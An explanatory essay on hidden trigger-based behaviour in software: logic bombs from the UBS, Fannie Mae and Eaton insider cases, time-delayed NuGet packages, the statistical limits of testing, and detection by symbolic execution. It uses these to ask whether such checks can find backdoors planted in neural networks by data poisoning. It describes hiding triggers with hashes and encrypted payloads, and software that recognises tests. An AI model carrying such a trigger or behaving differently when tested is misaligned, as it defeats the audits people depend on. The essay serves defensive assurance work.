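# Logic bombs, compiler trojans and the limits of testing: what software assurance can teach about neural networks

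## Hidden conditional behaviour and how software is checked for it

Hidden conditional behaviour is something a program does only under a particular condition, without the knowledge of the people who run it. The condition may be a date, a certain input, or the absence of something the program normally finds. Programmers have planted such behaviour to sabotage employers, get products through official tests and let intruders into other people's computers. Software engineers have developed several methods of looking for it. Researchers have since produced similar behaviour in neural networks, where it is less clear which of those methods still work.

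A harmless example fits into a few lines of Python, a common programming language:

```python
from datetime import date

name = input("Your name: ")
if date.today() == date(2031, 4, 1):
    print("Goodbye, " + name)
else:
    print("Hello, " + name)
```

The program asks for a name and prints a greeting. For a user called Ada, it prints "Hello, Ada" every day except 1 April 2031, when it prints "Goodbye, Ada".

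The condition in the line that begins with `if` is the *trigger*. The *payload* is what the program does when the trigger condition holds, here printing the wrong word. This payload is a joke, but if the programmer replaced it with an instruction to delete the user's files, the program would contain a *logic bomb*, which is code planted in a working program that stays inactive until its trigger condition holds and then does damage. The glossary definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires that somebody inserted the code on purpose, which rules out an ordinary bug that happens to appear only on leap days. When the trigger is a date or a time, people often call the code a "time bomb" instead.

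The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE, lists counters and random number generators as typical triggers besides dates. A counter can delay the payload until, for example, the thousandth run. A random number generator makes the failure hard to reproduce, because an engineer who repeats the run exactly may see nothing wrong.

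A *trojan* is a program that does its stated job and also something hidden that its user did not agree to. Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, credit the term "Trojan horse" to Dan Edwards and emphasise permissions. A program usually runs with the rights of whoever starts it, so if a payroll clerk runs a calendar tool, the tool can open every file the clerk can open, including files the tool's author could not otherwise reach.

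In software, a *backdoor* is a hidden way past access checks. Landwehr and colleagues, who use the older word "trapdoor", illustrate it with a cash machine. The machine is supposed to allow transactions only if the PIN the customer types matches the one on the card, but a dishonest programmer makes it also accept 9999 with any card. Typing 9999 is the trigger for the payload, which is access to the account.

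These terms overlap a good deal. A logic bomb can sit inside a trojan. A login program with a backdoor is arguably a trojan too, though most writers keep the two terms apart. Landwehr and colleagues concede that almost any malicious code counts as a Trojan horse, because its author has to disguise it well enough for somebody else to run it. "Backdoor" has several definitions even within software. One definition in NIST's *backdoor* entry is any undocumented way into a computer system, and another is a malicious program that listens for commands over a network. The first does not require bad intent, since developers sometimes leave in a shortcut they used for debugging. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* has a further definition that includes hidden hardware as well as software.

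In machine learning, "backdoor" means something else. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, define a *backdoor pattern* as a change to an input that triggers behaviour chosen by an attacker. Their example is a small square of white pixels. When someone adds the square to a photograph, a program that sorts photographs into categories returns the category the attacker wanted. A backdoor in a neural network is therefore closer to a logic bomb than to the cash-machine trick, because its defining feature is hidden behaviour tied to a trigger, whether or not anyone gains access to anything. Vassilev and colleagues accept "trojan" as another name for the same thing, and add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the model would misbehave often enough to make its users suspicious.

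### From source code to binary

The greeting program above is *source code*, the text that programmers write and read. Python runs more or less directly from this text. For much other software, a program called a *compiler* first translates the source code into machine instructions, and users receive the resulting file, called a *binary* ("object code" in older papers). Compiling is one step of the *build*, the process that collects the source code, fetches components that other people wrote (the program's *dependencies*), runs the compiler and packs the results into the files that the producer ships.

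Anyone who can read Python can find the trigger in the greeting program within seconds. In a binary, the same condition is a few numeric machine instructions among thousands or millions of others. Landwehr and colleagues point out that a binary is a good hiding place because people find binaries so hard to understand, which is also why software companies sell them on different terms from source code.

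Hidden behaviour can enter at several points along this path:

- **The source code.** Anyone with permission to change the files can add a few lines. The change can also be indirect: a programmer who unknowingly uses a trojan text editor lends it the right to alter those files.
- **The dependencies.** A component from outside can carry behaviour that nobody on the project wrote or read.
- **The compiler.** A tampered compiler can add instructions to the binary while the source code stays clean, as Ken Thompson famously described in 1984.
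- **The rest of the build.** Someone who controls the build machine can swap a file just before compilation, or build from a different version of the source code than the published one.
- **Distribution and use.** An attacker can replace the finished file on a download server, or alter it on the user's own computer after installation.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software from tampering between its authors and its users, maps this more formally. It labels nine points of attack A to I, from the producer to the way the customer uses the product, and the same threats recur inside every dependency. The specification offers little protection against point A, because securing the path from producer to customer does not stop a producer who means to ship malicious software.

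There are no good statistics on how often hidden behaviour enters at each point, but Landwehr and colleagues sorted 50 documented security flaws by the stage at which each one entered. They traced 22 to design, 15 to source code, 3 to maintenance, 1 to binaries and 9 to changes to software already in operation. Most of the 50 were honest mistakes. Of the ten that the taxonomy classes as malicious, nine entered during operation and one in a binary, with none in the original source code. The sample is old, small and full of early computer viruses, and Landwehr and colleagues warn against generalising from it. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that careful reading of source code is enough against somebody who means harm.

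### Testing, code review and provenance

*Testing* means running the program and comparing what it does with what it should do. In *black-box testing* the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Because testing examines the product itself, it can in principle expose a payload inserted at any point on the path, including by a tampered compiler. But it covers only the conditions that the tester tries. Someone who tries the greeting program with a hundred different names on a Tuesday in 2026 will find no fault in it. A short script that set the computer's clock forward one day at a time would expose the trigger in minutes, in fewer than 2,000 runs, but the tester would first have to suspect that the date matters.

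In *code review*, people or automated tools read source code, or a proposed change to it, before a project accepts it. Reviewers examine the text, so they can find a trigger condition even when it does not hold. Landwehr and colleagues thought that careful examination could reveal most flaws in source code, including intentional ones, but they listed reasons why it often fails in practice: much software is never read this way, customers often receive no source code, and those who do seldom have the staff to go through it. A programmer who expects a review can also disguise the flaw. A reviewer would immediately notice the extra condition in the cash machine's code, but would find it much harder to spot a special password added to a long file of genuine ones, because the code that reads the file is ordinary.

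CWE recommends combining the two methods against logic bombs. Engineers run their tests while a tool records which lines of the program execute, then closely inspect the lines that never ran. In the greeting program, every line has run after a week of tests except the one that prints "Goodbye", so the tool's report shows the reviewer where the payload is. But the method depends on the payload having its own line. If the programmer had instead stored a greeting for each day of the year in a table, with one odd entry, a single line could look up the day's greeting. That line would run every day, so the tool would report nothing unusual.

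*Provenance* is a checkable record of what a file was made from, by whom and by what process. It addresses a gap that the other checks leave open. A team may review its source code thoroughly but ship a binary that somebody built from different source code, and then the customer learns nothing from the review about the program on their machine.

The build system writes a record that lists the version of the source code it used and the steps it followed. It then attaches a digital signature, a piece of data that others can verify but cannot produce without a secret key. The customer's software verifies the signature and compares the record with what it should contain. A record gives more assurance the harder it is to forge, and SLSA grades builds accordingly. Build Level 1 requires only that a record exist, which helps against mistakes but hardly at all against an attacker. Level 2 requires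 a signature from a hosted build service, so that tampering after the build can be detected. Level 3 requires the service to keep separate builds from influencing one another and to keep its signing key out of reach of the build steps, which is meant to stop tampering during the build.

Another way to gain confidence in a binary is to rebuild it. A *reproducible build* gives a bit-for-bit identical binary whenever the source code and tools are the same, so outsiders can repeat the build and compare the files. If the files match, tampering on the producer's build machine is unlikely to explain anything odd in the binary. The comparison is weaker evidence if everyone uses the same compromised tool, since they will all get the same compromised file. SLSA also does not treat reproducible builds as an answer to bad source code. The greeting program would still print "Goodbye" on 1 April 2031 even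 if it had a signed, complete and accurate record of its origin, confirmed by ten independent rebuilds.

Code review and provenance are therefore both necessary, because reviewers assess the source code and provenance links the binary to the source they reviewed.

### What changes with a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its *weights*, the numbers by which it multiplies and combines its inputs. A modern language model has billions of them. Developers write the code that does this arithmetic, but they do not choose the weights or write the resulting behaviour line by line. They collect data and write training code, which uses the data to produce a file of weights. The training code feeds examples to the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous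 number of times. Language models usually go through a long first stage, *pre-training*, on vast amounts of text, where the task is to predict a missing part of the text from the rest, and then *fine-tuning* on a smaller set of examples for particular tasks.

This gives an attacker an entry point with no close counterpart in ordinary software. In *data poisoning*, an attacker places chosen examples in the training data so that the trained model acquires a chosen behaviour. To produce the white-square backdoor, the attacker adds the square to some of the training photographs and gives them the wrong label. The model then learns to associate the square with that label, just as it learns to associate whiskers with "cat". The training code can contain nothing malicious, so a reviewer who read all of it would not find the attack. Attackers with more access can also tamper with the training process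 or alter the weights directly, which resembles tampering with a build or a binary.

Comparing a neural network's training data to source code, training to the build, and the weights to the binary is useful up to a point. However, source code specifies what the program will do, and a compiler is meant to preserve that meaning, while a million labelled photographs do not specify what the network will do with the next one. The weights contain no line with a date in it for a reviewer to find, and in most networks every input passes through the same arithmetic, so there is no unexecuted line for a tool to report either.

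Anyone with access to a network can still test it by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs. Code review can still cover the training code. A provenance record can name the code and the data, but it is much less clear what a reader could conclude from it. Which of these checks can still find hidden behaviour, or give good reason to believe there is none, when the product is a set of weights?

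## Logic bombs planted by insiders: UBS PaineWebber, Fannie Mae and Eaton

Some of the best-documented logic bombs come from American criminal trials of *insiders*, people whose jobs gave them access to the systems they attacked. Roger Duronio worked on computers at UBS PaineWebber, Rajendrasinh Makwana at Fannie Mae and Davis Lu at Eaton.

### UBS PaineWebber, 2002

Duronio was a systems administrator for the brokerage firm UBS PaineWebber in New Jersey and could access the firm's whole network, including from his home computer. The US Department of Justice's *Disgruntled UBS PaineWebber Employee Charged with Allegedly Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2002) reports the prosecutors' allegation that he built the bomb between about November 2001 and February 2002. He was angry that his annual bonus was $32,500 rather than the $50,000 he had expected. He resigned on 22 February.

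The trigger was set for 9:30 a.m. on Monday 4 March 2002, when the stock market opened. The payload deleted files on over 1,000 of the roughly 1,500 networked computers in the firm's branch offices. A forensic reviewer, writing in the SANS Institute's *Information Ordnance Logic Bombs Forensics and the Tragical History of Roger Duronio*, recalls that the code was only about 50 lines of C.

Duronio also hoped to profit. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former UBS Computer Systems Manager Gets 97 Months for Unleashing "Logic Bomb"* (2006), he went straight from the office to his broker on the day he resigned and bought put options, contracts that gain value when a share price falls. The price held steady, and he lost all of the roughly $23,000 he had spent.

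Nobody found the code before it ran. Government experts later testified that someone had used Duronio's account to write, distribute and install it, and they traced its creation to his home computer. The firm spent more than $3 million assessing and repairing the damage. In July 2006 a jury convicted him of securities fraud and computer fraud but acquitted him on two counts of mail fraud. That December a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to pay $3.1 million in restitution.

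Some accounts put the number of machines at about 2,000. *Smoke 'Em Out* (Belani and Jones, 2007) describes a network of over 2,000 important servers. Jones was the government's forensics expert at the trial. *Spotlight On* (Cappelli, Caron and colleagues, 2008), a review of insider cases from the CERT security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, describes an unnamed case that closely matches Duronio's, in which nearly 2,000 servers went down in the main office and 370 in branches. These counts differ from the Justice Department's, possibly because they cover different kinds of machine.

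### Fannie Mae, 2008

Makwana was a contractor who looked after Unix servers for the mortgage company Fannie Mae in Urbana, Maryland. In October 2008 he changed a setting on the servers without his supervisor's permission, apparently without malice, and Fannie Mae dismissed him for it on 24 October. BetaNews' *Fannie Mae dodges a contractor's logic bomb* (2009) reports that he was dismissed at about 1:30 p.m. and returned his badge and laptop at about 4:45. Citing an FBI affidavit, Prince's *Fired Engineer at Fannie Mae Accused of Planting Malware Time Bomb* (2009) reports that the procurement department controlled contractors' access and did not end Makwana's until late that evening. CRN's *Fannie Mae Servers Targeted By Logic Bomb* gives the time as 10 p.m. at the earliest, more than eight hours after the dismissal.

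Makwana planted his code that day at the bottom of a legitimate script that ran every morning at nine to check the servers' connections to their data storage. About a page of blank lines separated his code from the rest of the script, so an engineer who scrolled to what looked like the end of the file would have seen nothing wrong.

The payload was set to trigger on the morning of 31 January 2009, when it would have spread to every server on the network and destroyed the data there. According to TechNewsWorld, it would also have disabled the monitoring systems and shown the words "Server Graveyard" to anyone who logged in. The FBI agent on the case counted about 4,000 servers and estimated that the damage would have cost millions of dollars and might have closed the company for at least a week. The US Department of Justice's *Fannie Mae Computer Intruder Sentenced to Over 3 Years in Prison*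 (2010) puts the number of servers at almost 5,000.

On 29 October, five days after the dismissal and 94 days before the trigger date, another engineer came across the code by chance. BetaNews reported that he noticed the blank page, which the script had not had before. Investigators then traced the code to Makwana through logs and his laptop. A jury convicted him in October 2010, and a judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

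### Eaton, 2019

Lu had worked as a software developer for a company in Ohio since 2007. The Justice Department does not name the company, but Gizmodo's *A Dev Built a Kill Switch That Activated When He Got Fired* cites a local report that it was Eaton, which makes power-management equipment. In 2018 a reorganisation reduced Lu's responsibilities and system access, and he began to sabotage the company's network.

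The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes several pieces of code that Lu had planted by 4 August 2019. One kept starting new tasks on a server without ending the old ones, until the server hung or crashed. Another deleted colleagues' profile files. A third was a logic bomb, which prosecutors called a "kill switch". It checked whether Lu's account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's central list of user accounts, and locked every user out if it was not. Lu named this code "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory".

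The bomb went off on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world. The Justice Department's releases differ on what happened to Lu that day. The one quoted above says the company put him on leave and asked for his laptop, while *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code* says the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials. Either way, the loss of his account triggered the code.

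Lu was caught through his other sabotage, when engineers investigating the August crashes found unauthorised code on a server and traced it to his user ID. PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'* reports that only Lu could reach that server, which also held the kill switch, but ITPro's *'Insiders don't need to break in'* reports that other developers had access too. It is unclear whether the engineers found the switch before or after it fired. Lu admitted in October 2019 that he had written code behind the disruption, but his lawyer later maintained that he was innocent. A jury convicted him in March 2025. In July the judge refused him a new trial (Salvatore, 2025, *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial*), and in August she sentenced him to four years in prison. The company had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

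### Why tests would have missed the triggers

Duronio and Makwana had to pick a date in advance, and both picked one that fell after they had left. Lu could not know when he would lose his job, or whether he would, so he set his bomb to go off if he did. It would have stayed inactive for as long as the company employed him.

Neither kind of trigger shows up in ordinary operation. Every morning before 31 January 2009, the date check at Fannie Mae would have come out false and the rest of the script would have run normally. At Eaton, the check on Lu's account gave the harmless result for as long as he worked there, and would have done so no matter how many users logged in or how heavily they used the system. Months of trouble-free operation were therefore no evidence that either system was free of a bomb.

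*Acceptance tests*, which an organisation runs before it puts software into service, would have had the same difficulty. Testers normally run them on the current date, with working accounts, and check that the software does what its specification requires. Setting the clock forward, as with the greeting program, could have exposed the date triggers, though ideally on an isolated machine because Makwana's payload would have tried to spread. Lu's trigger was harder to set off in a test. A careful tester might well disable an account to check that its user loses access, but it would probably be a dummy account, and a real one chosen at random would almost certainly belong to somebody else. To find the bomb, the tester would have had to disable Lu's account and then check whether everybody else could still log in.

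It is also doubtful that any of this code went through acceptance tests. Makwana edited a script that was already in daily use. In the CERT case that resembles Duronio's, the administrator sent out his bomb with the firm's standard tools for distributing software. In the older sample from Landwehr and colleagues, too, nearly all the malicious code entered systems already in operation.

### The CERT case files

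Among the more than 200 cases in CERT's database, Cappelli and colleagues found 15 insiders who had used programming to attack an organisation. Six of them had used logic bombs. Only two were programmers by trade. Five were system administrators, and the rest included managers, students and a salesman. Ten wanted revenge on an employer.

One administrator who feared being laid off hid code that would have wiped more than 70 servers on his next birthday. He kept his job but left the code in place. A programming error stopped it from working on the day, so he allegedly fixed the error and set the bomb for the following year. A colleague investigating a system error found it a few months before it was due to go off. Another administrator tested his bomb three times on the company's own network before deploying it, and also sabotaged the backups.

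Cappelli and colleagues judge that *change controls*, which record and check every alteration to important software, might have caught the insider's changes in all 15 cases before the malicious code went live. Some of the organisations had tools that logged changes, but either the tools let one person release software without anyone else's approval, or nobody audited the logs for unauthorised changes. Review after release also mattered, because some of the crimes continued long after the altered code was in use. At one state agency, a manager disabled the single line that notified the security office whenever somebody used a certain function, and then committed fraud for more than two years. Comparing the running version with the approved one during that time could have revealed the change.

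This evidence has a serious selection bias, because a database of known cases contains only the attacks that somebody discovered. It leaves out undiscovered bombs that have not yet gone off and bombs whose damage was mistaken for an ordinary failure. Companies also keep some incidents private, a security consultant told ITPro. A malicious change that a reviewer rejects before release may never be recorded as a case, so the database probably also undercounts the attacks that review stops. The 15 cases therefore cannot show how common logic bombs are or what share of them review would stop.

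In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) examined 30 cases of sabotage, selected from 49 because their files held enough information. They warned that nobody could generalise from these cases with any confidence. In 93% of them the insider had exploited weak access controls, a category that includes being able to release code without anyone verifying it. The study had no comparison group of organisations that suffered no sabotage, so this figure does not show how much difference better controls would have made.

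### Time-delayed code in public packages

A programmer can also plant a logic bomb in a company without working there. One way is through the company's software dependencies, many of which are free packages from public registries. Pandya (2025), in *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads*, reports on nine malicious packages in NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. Someone using the name "shanhai666" published them in 2023 and 2024, and they had been downloaded 9,488 times in total. This figure doesn't show how many companies were affected, since one user can download a package many times.

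Most of the packages properly helped programs work with databases. Each had thousands of lines of working code and about 20 lines that compared the current date with a trigger date, 8 August 2027 in one package and 29 November 2028 in others. After that date, every database query would have a 20% chance of shutting down the whole program. The randomness would make each crash look like an accident, even though a program would crash after only about five queries on average.

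The ninth package, Sharp7Extend, was for software that communicates with industrial controllers made by Siemens, and its sabotage was active immediately rather than from 2027. Until June 2028, each operation again had a 20% chance of shutting the program down. A second payload let commands to the controller through normally for the first 30 to 90 minutes after the program started. After that, about 80% of them never reached the controller, though the software reported success.

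Pandya argues that the delay gets the package through initial testing. That is plausible for the silent failures, because a developer who tries a new component for ten minutes would see every command arrive. It is less convincing for the package as a whole. A test with ten of the affected operations would have only about an 11% chance of finishing without a crash, though a developer might blame a crash on the network.

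Pandya works for Socket, which sells tools for detecting malicious packages, so the company has a commercial interest in the threat. But its researchers did find the code by examining the packages, about 21 months before the first of the 2027 and 2028 dates. SC Media's *Time-delayed malware spread by nefarious NuGet packages* reports that all nine have been removed from the registry. Software that already contains one of the packages still has it, and by 2027 the developer who added it may have moved to another company.

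### What stopped or limited the damage

Of the three prosecuted bombs, only Makwana's failed to go off, and that was because a colleague happened to read the right file. The birthday bomb in the CERT files ended in much the same way. A company can depend less on luck if it stores an approved copy of each important script and uses a tool to compare the live version with it every day. A page of blank lines may hide code from someone scrolling through a script, but the tool would report both the blank lines and the code added below them.

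*Separation of duties* means dividing a critical task so that no single person can complete it. In software, whoever writes a change cannot also release it, and a second person has to approve it first. Cappelli and colleagues thought that enforcing this rule by technical means might have prevented the crimes they studied. Its effectiveness depends on how carefully the second person reviews the change and on knowing who made it. One programmer in the CERT files submitted his logic bomb from his boss's computer under his boss's username. Administrators are especially hard to constrain because they often run the system that is supposed to enforce the rule. Belani and Jones recommend sending logs to a central place where nobody can alter them, and report that logs beyond the insider's control were key to solving their cases.

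Removing an insider's access promptly helps only if they have not already planted the code. Had Fannie Mae closed Makwana's account when it dismissed him, he could not have used it to plant code later that day. Duronio had finished his bomb before he resigned, so closing his account when he left would not have disarmed it. Disabling Lu's account triggered his code. CERT's advice to deactivate a leaver's accounts promptly is still sound, but a company worried about a particular employee should also search its scripts and scheduled jobs for references to that person's account, preferably before disabling it.

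Backups can make the damage from a payload temporary, although they don't stop it from running. They have to be out of the insider's reach, because he may sabotage them too, as the administrator did to his employer's. If a long time passes before the payload runs, the bomb is also copied into the backups. Had nobody noticed Makwana's script, three months of backups would have included it, and restoring the latest one would have restored the bomb along with the data. Engineers would have had to find and remove the code first.

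Testing found none of these insiders' bombs. Cappelli and colleagues recommend that independent testers do *regression testing*, which means repeating earlier tests after every change to check that what used to work still does. This could have caught the fraud at the state agency, because a test that used the function and then looked for the notice to the security office would have failed on any day of the year. It would not have caught the birthday bomb unless somebody had run the tests on the birthday.

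## What testing can and cannot show: Dijkstra's multiplier

A program can usually run under far too many conditions for anyone to test them all. Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, made this argument about a hardware multiplier, which is much simpler than a brokerage firm's network.

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) describes a machine at his university in Eindhoven with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits). Each integer has 2²⁷ (about 134 million) possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ (about 18 quadrillion) possible pairs. One multiplication took "some tens of microseconds", so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years.

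Dijkstra repeated the calculation in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, this time assuming a speed of 2¹⁴ (16,384) multiplications a second. The total is then 2⁴⁰ seconds, or about 35,000 years, but he rounded it to 10¹² seconds, then to 10⁷ days and finally to 30,000 years. His two answers differ mainly because he assumed different speeds. At 2¹⁴ a second, each multiplication takes 61 microseconds, whereas about 18 microseconds each is enough to reach 10,000 years.

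The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knows in advance which ones. A programmer who writes a × b wants to rely on the product without thinking about the particular numbers, and can do so only if the circuit would multiply any pair correctly.

Someone who treats the circuit as a black box can test only a sample of the pairs, which works well enough for a fault that affects many of them. If the circuit went wrong whenever the first number had one particular value, random tests at 2¹⁴ a second would find the fault in a little over two hours on average. If it went wrong for just one pair, finding the fault would take 35,000 years on average.

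Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. He derived this from the case of a black box, and his remedy was to look inside, though people often quote the conclusion as a dismissal of testing. An engineer who understands how a mechanism works can sometimes show that if certain cases come out right, all the others must too. For example, one common design of multiplier does long multiplication in binary with a grid of about 700 small circuits, each of which adds two or three binary digits. Each circuit has at most eight possible inputs, so fewer than 6,000 checks cover them all. If they all pass, ordinary arithmetic is enough to prove that the grid gives the right product for every pair of numbers, provided the wiring follows the design.

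Dijkstra estimated that if a program has N parts, each correct with probability p, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly pᴺ. A program with 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has only about a 37% chance of being correct. Because this chance shrinks as programs grow, he wanted programmers to structure their programs from the start so that somebody could check them by reasoning.

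### How much a clean run of tests is worth

A sample cannot prove that there are no faults, but it can limit how often they are likely to appear. Suppose a program fails on an unknown fraction p of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws n inputs independently from that same use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can then ask how large p would have to be for a clean run to have only a 5% chance:

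(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication can be fairly confident that its rate is below 1%, but has no good reason to think it is below 0.1%.

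The rule also applies to hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in 10⁹ hours, although the official figure excluded software faults. Showing with 95% confidence that a piece of software meets that requirement would take about 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is strict but not absurdly so, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

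Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. Ten copies would cut this to 114,000 years and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

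Engineers get diminishing returns from fixing each fault as they find it, because the faults that show up most often tend to get fixed first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time during debugging. This improvement of less than four times took almost twelve times as much total testing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

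Another possible shortcut is to have three teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. However, Butler and Finelli found no good reason to assume independence. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers could measure the rate of joint failures directly, but for a very reliable system this would take as long as the original test.

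Computers have become much faster since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far more hours of operation, but they stand by their basic message. As the number of tests grows, more of the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the *oracle*, the means of deciding whether each output is right. If the oracle wrongly accepts one kind of bad output, running more tests will not reveal the mistake.

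How much testing can show depends on the software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, 16 days of testing could be enough for a system that receives only one input a month, if a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second. They regard such slow systems as untypical, since a flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second.

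### Why a planted trigger is harder to find

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble future use. If testers ran the greeting program three million times in 2026 without a fault, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of one failure in a million runs. That bound would be correct for 2026, but the program would fail on every run on 1 April 2031, a date the tests did not cover.

An accidental bug can also depend on a condition that testers miss, but nobody chose that condition to avoid detection, so there is some chance that the tests will trigger it. An attacker can choose a condition that testers are unlikely to try, or write a program that recognises the test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. People can often tolerate an accidental bug that appears once in a billion inputs, but that rarity offers no protection against an attacker who knows which input triggers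 it and can send it at any time.

Testers could respond by drawing from all possible inputs rather than typical ones. Suppose the trigger is a single 64-bit number, the size of eight characters of plain text. There are 2⁶⁴ such numbers, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and every additional bit would double the time.

After a year of random tests at that speed, the testers would have about a 1 in 585 chance of having hit the trigger. If they had not, they could conclude from the 3/n rule that fewer than about one random input in 10¹⁶ causes a failure. That conclusion would be correct, because the real figure is one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but it would be useless against an attacker who knows the trigger.

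Short triggers are much easier to find. The cash machine that accepted 9999 with any card could be given only 10,000 different PINs. A tester who spent ten seconds on each could try them all with one card in about 28 hours, and would find that the machine accepted 9999 as well as the card's real PIN.

Nobody can try every 64-bit number, and a programmer can use a *hash function* to hide the trigger even from people who read the source code. A hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length, called its *hash*. A cryptographic hash function is quick to calculate, but nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its hash except to guess inputs and hash each guess. Websites use such functions to avoid storing passwords. They store only the hash of each password and compare it with the hash of whatever the visitor types.

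A program can store its trigger in the same way. The code then contains the hash but not the trigger, so a reviewer can see that some input will start the payload but not which one. If the trigger is a random 64-bit number, guessing it takes as long as black-box testing would. The reviewer may not need to find the trigger if the payload is readable. But the author can also encrypt the payload with a key derived from the trigger, and then the reviewer sees only meaningless data. Attackers can also use a trigger that only the holder of a secret key can produce, as in the XZ Utils backdoor.

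Hashing does not protect a trigger that is easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 dates, and a laptop could hash them all in well under a second. A comparison with a stored hash can also look suspicious. It would seem normal in a login program, but a reviewer who found one in a calendar tool should ask what it was for.

### Code coverage and symbolic execution

Testers who can see inside the program can do better than try random inputs. A coverage tool shows them which lines have never run, and they can look for inputs that reach those lines. But running a line once does not show that it works for every value. One test is enough to cover the statement that multiplies a by b, but it leaves almost all of Dijkstra's 2⁵⁴ pairs untried.

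Testers can also try to cover every path through the program, meaning every combination of branches, but this quickly becomes impossible. If a program has 30 independent "if" statements in a row, two well-chosen tests can cover both outcomes of every statement, but there are 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. A payload that depends on three of these conditions at once might stay inactive in both tests.

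*Symbolic execution* replaces the guessing of inputs with algebra. Brumley, Hartwig and colleagues (2007), in *Automatically Identifying Trigger-based Behavior in Malware*, explain it with a program that floods a website with traffic at 10:06 on 9 November. A tester who set the clock to a random minute of the year would have about one chance in half a million of seeing the attack. Their tool, MineSweeper, treats the clock's reading as an unknown instead:

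1. The analyst chooses which inputs to treat as unknown, such as the time, the keyboard or messages from the network. MineSweeper then runs the program.
2. When the program reaches a branch that depends on an unknown, such as a check that the day is the 9th, MineSweeper writes down the condition for going each way.
3. A *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, works out whether each way is possible.
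4. MineSweeper follows the possible paths and repeats the process at each new branch. After four checks, one path has the conditions day = 9, hour = 10, month = 11 and minute = 6.
5. The solver returns a time that satisfies all four. MineSweeper runs the program again with this time, in a controlled environment, so the analyst can watch the payload.

MineSweeper works on binaries, which matters because analysts seldom have the source code of malware. Brumley and colleagues report that it found the hidden behaviour in several real malicious programs, usually in less than 30 minutes. They thought an analyst working by hand might have needed days.

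A tool of this kind might also have exposed Davis Lu's kill switch. If the analyst had it treat the answers from Active Directory as unknowns, it could explore what happens when Lu's account is disabled, even if nobody suspected him.

The solver sometimes takes too long on a branch, and MineSweeper then moves on to another, so Brumley and colleagues do not claim that it explores every path. Hashed triggers are particularly hard because the solver would have to reverse the hash function to find an input that satisfies the condition, and it has no practical way to do that.

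Even a tool that reached every line of code would need a way to recognise a payload. *TriggerScope* (Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a navigation app for soldiers that shows the shortest route until a certain date and a longer one afterwards. The app uses the same permissions and contacts the same server in both cases. Running the hidden code would produce an ordinary route, which a tool could not identify as wrong without a detailed description of what the app should do.

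Fratantonio and colleagues therefore looked for suspicious conditions rather than suspicious payloads. Their tool searches Android apps for very narrow checks on the time, the phone's location or incoming text messages, then works out whether each check controls a sensitive operation. They ran it on 9,582 apps from Google's app store and reported false alarms for 0.38% of them, or about 36 apps. The tool detected all the malicious apps in a separate test set and found two backdoors in apps that had seemed harmless.

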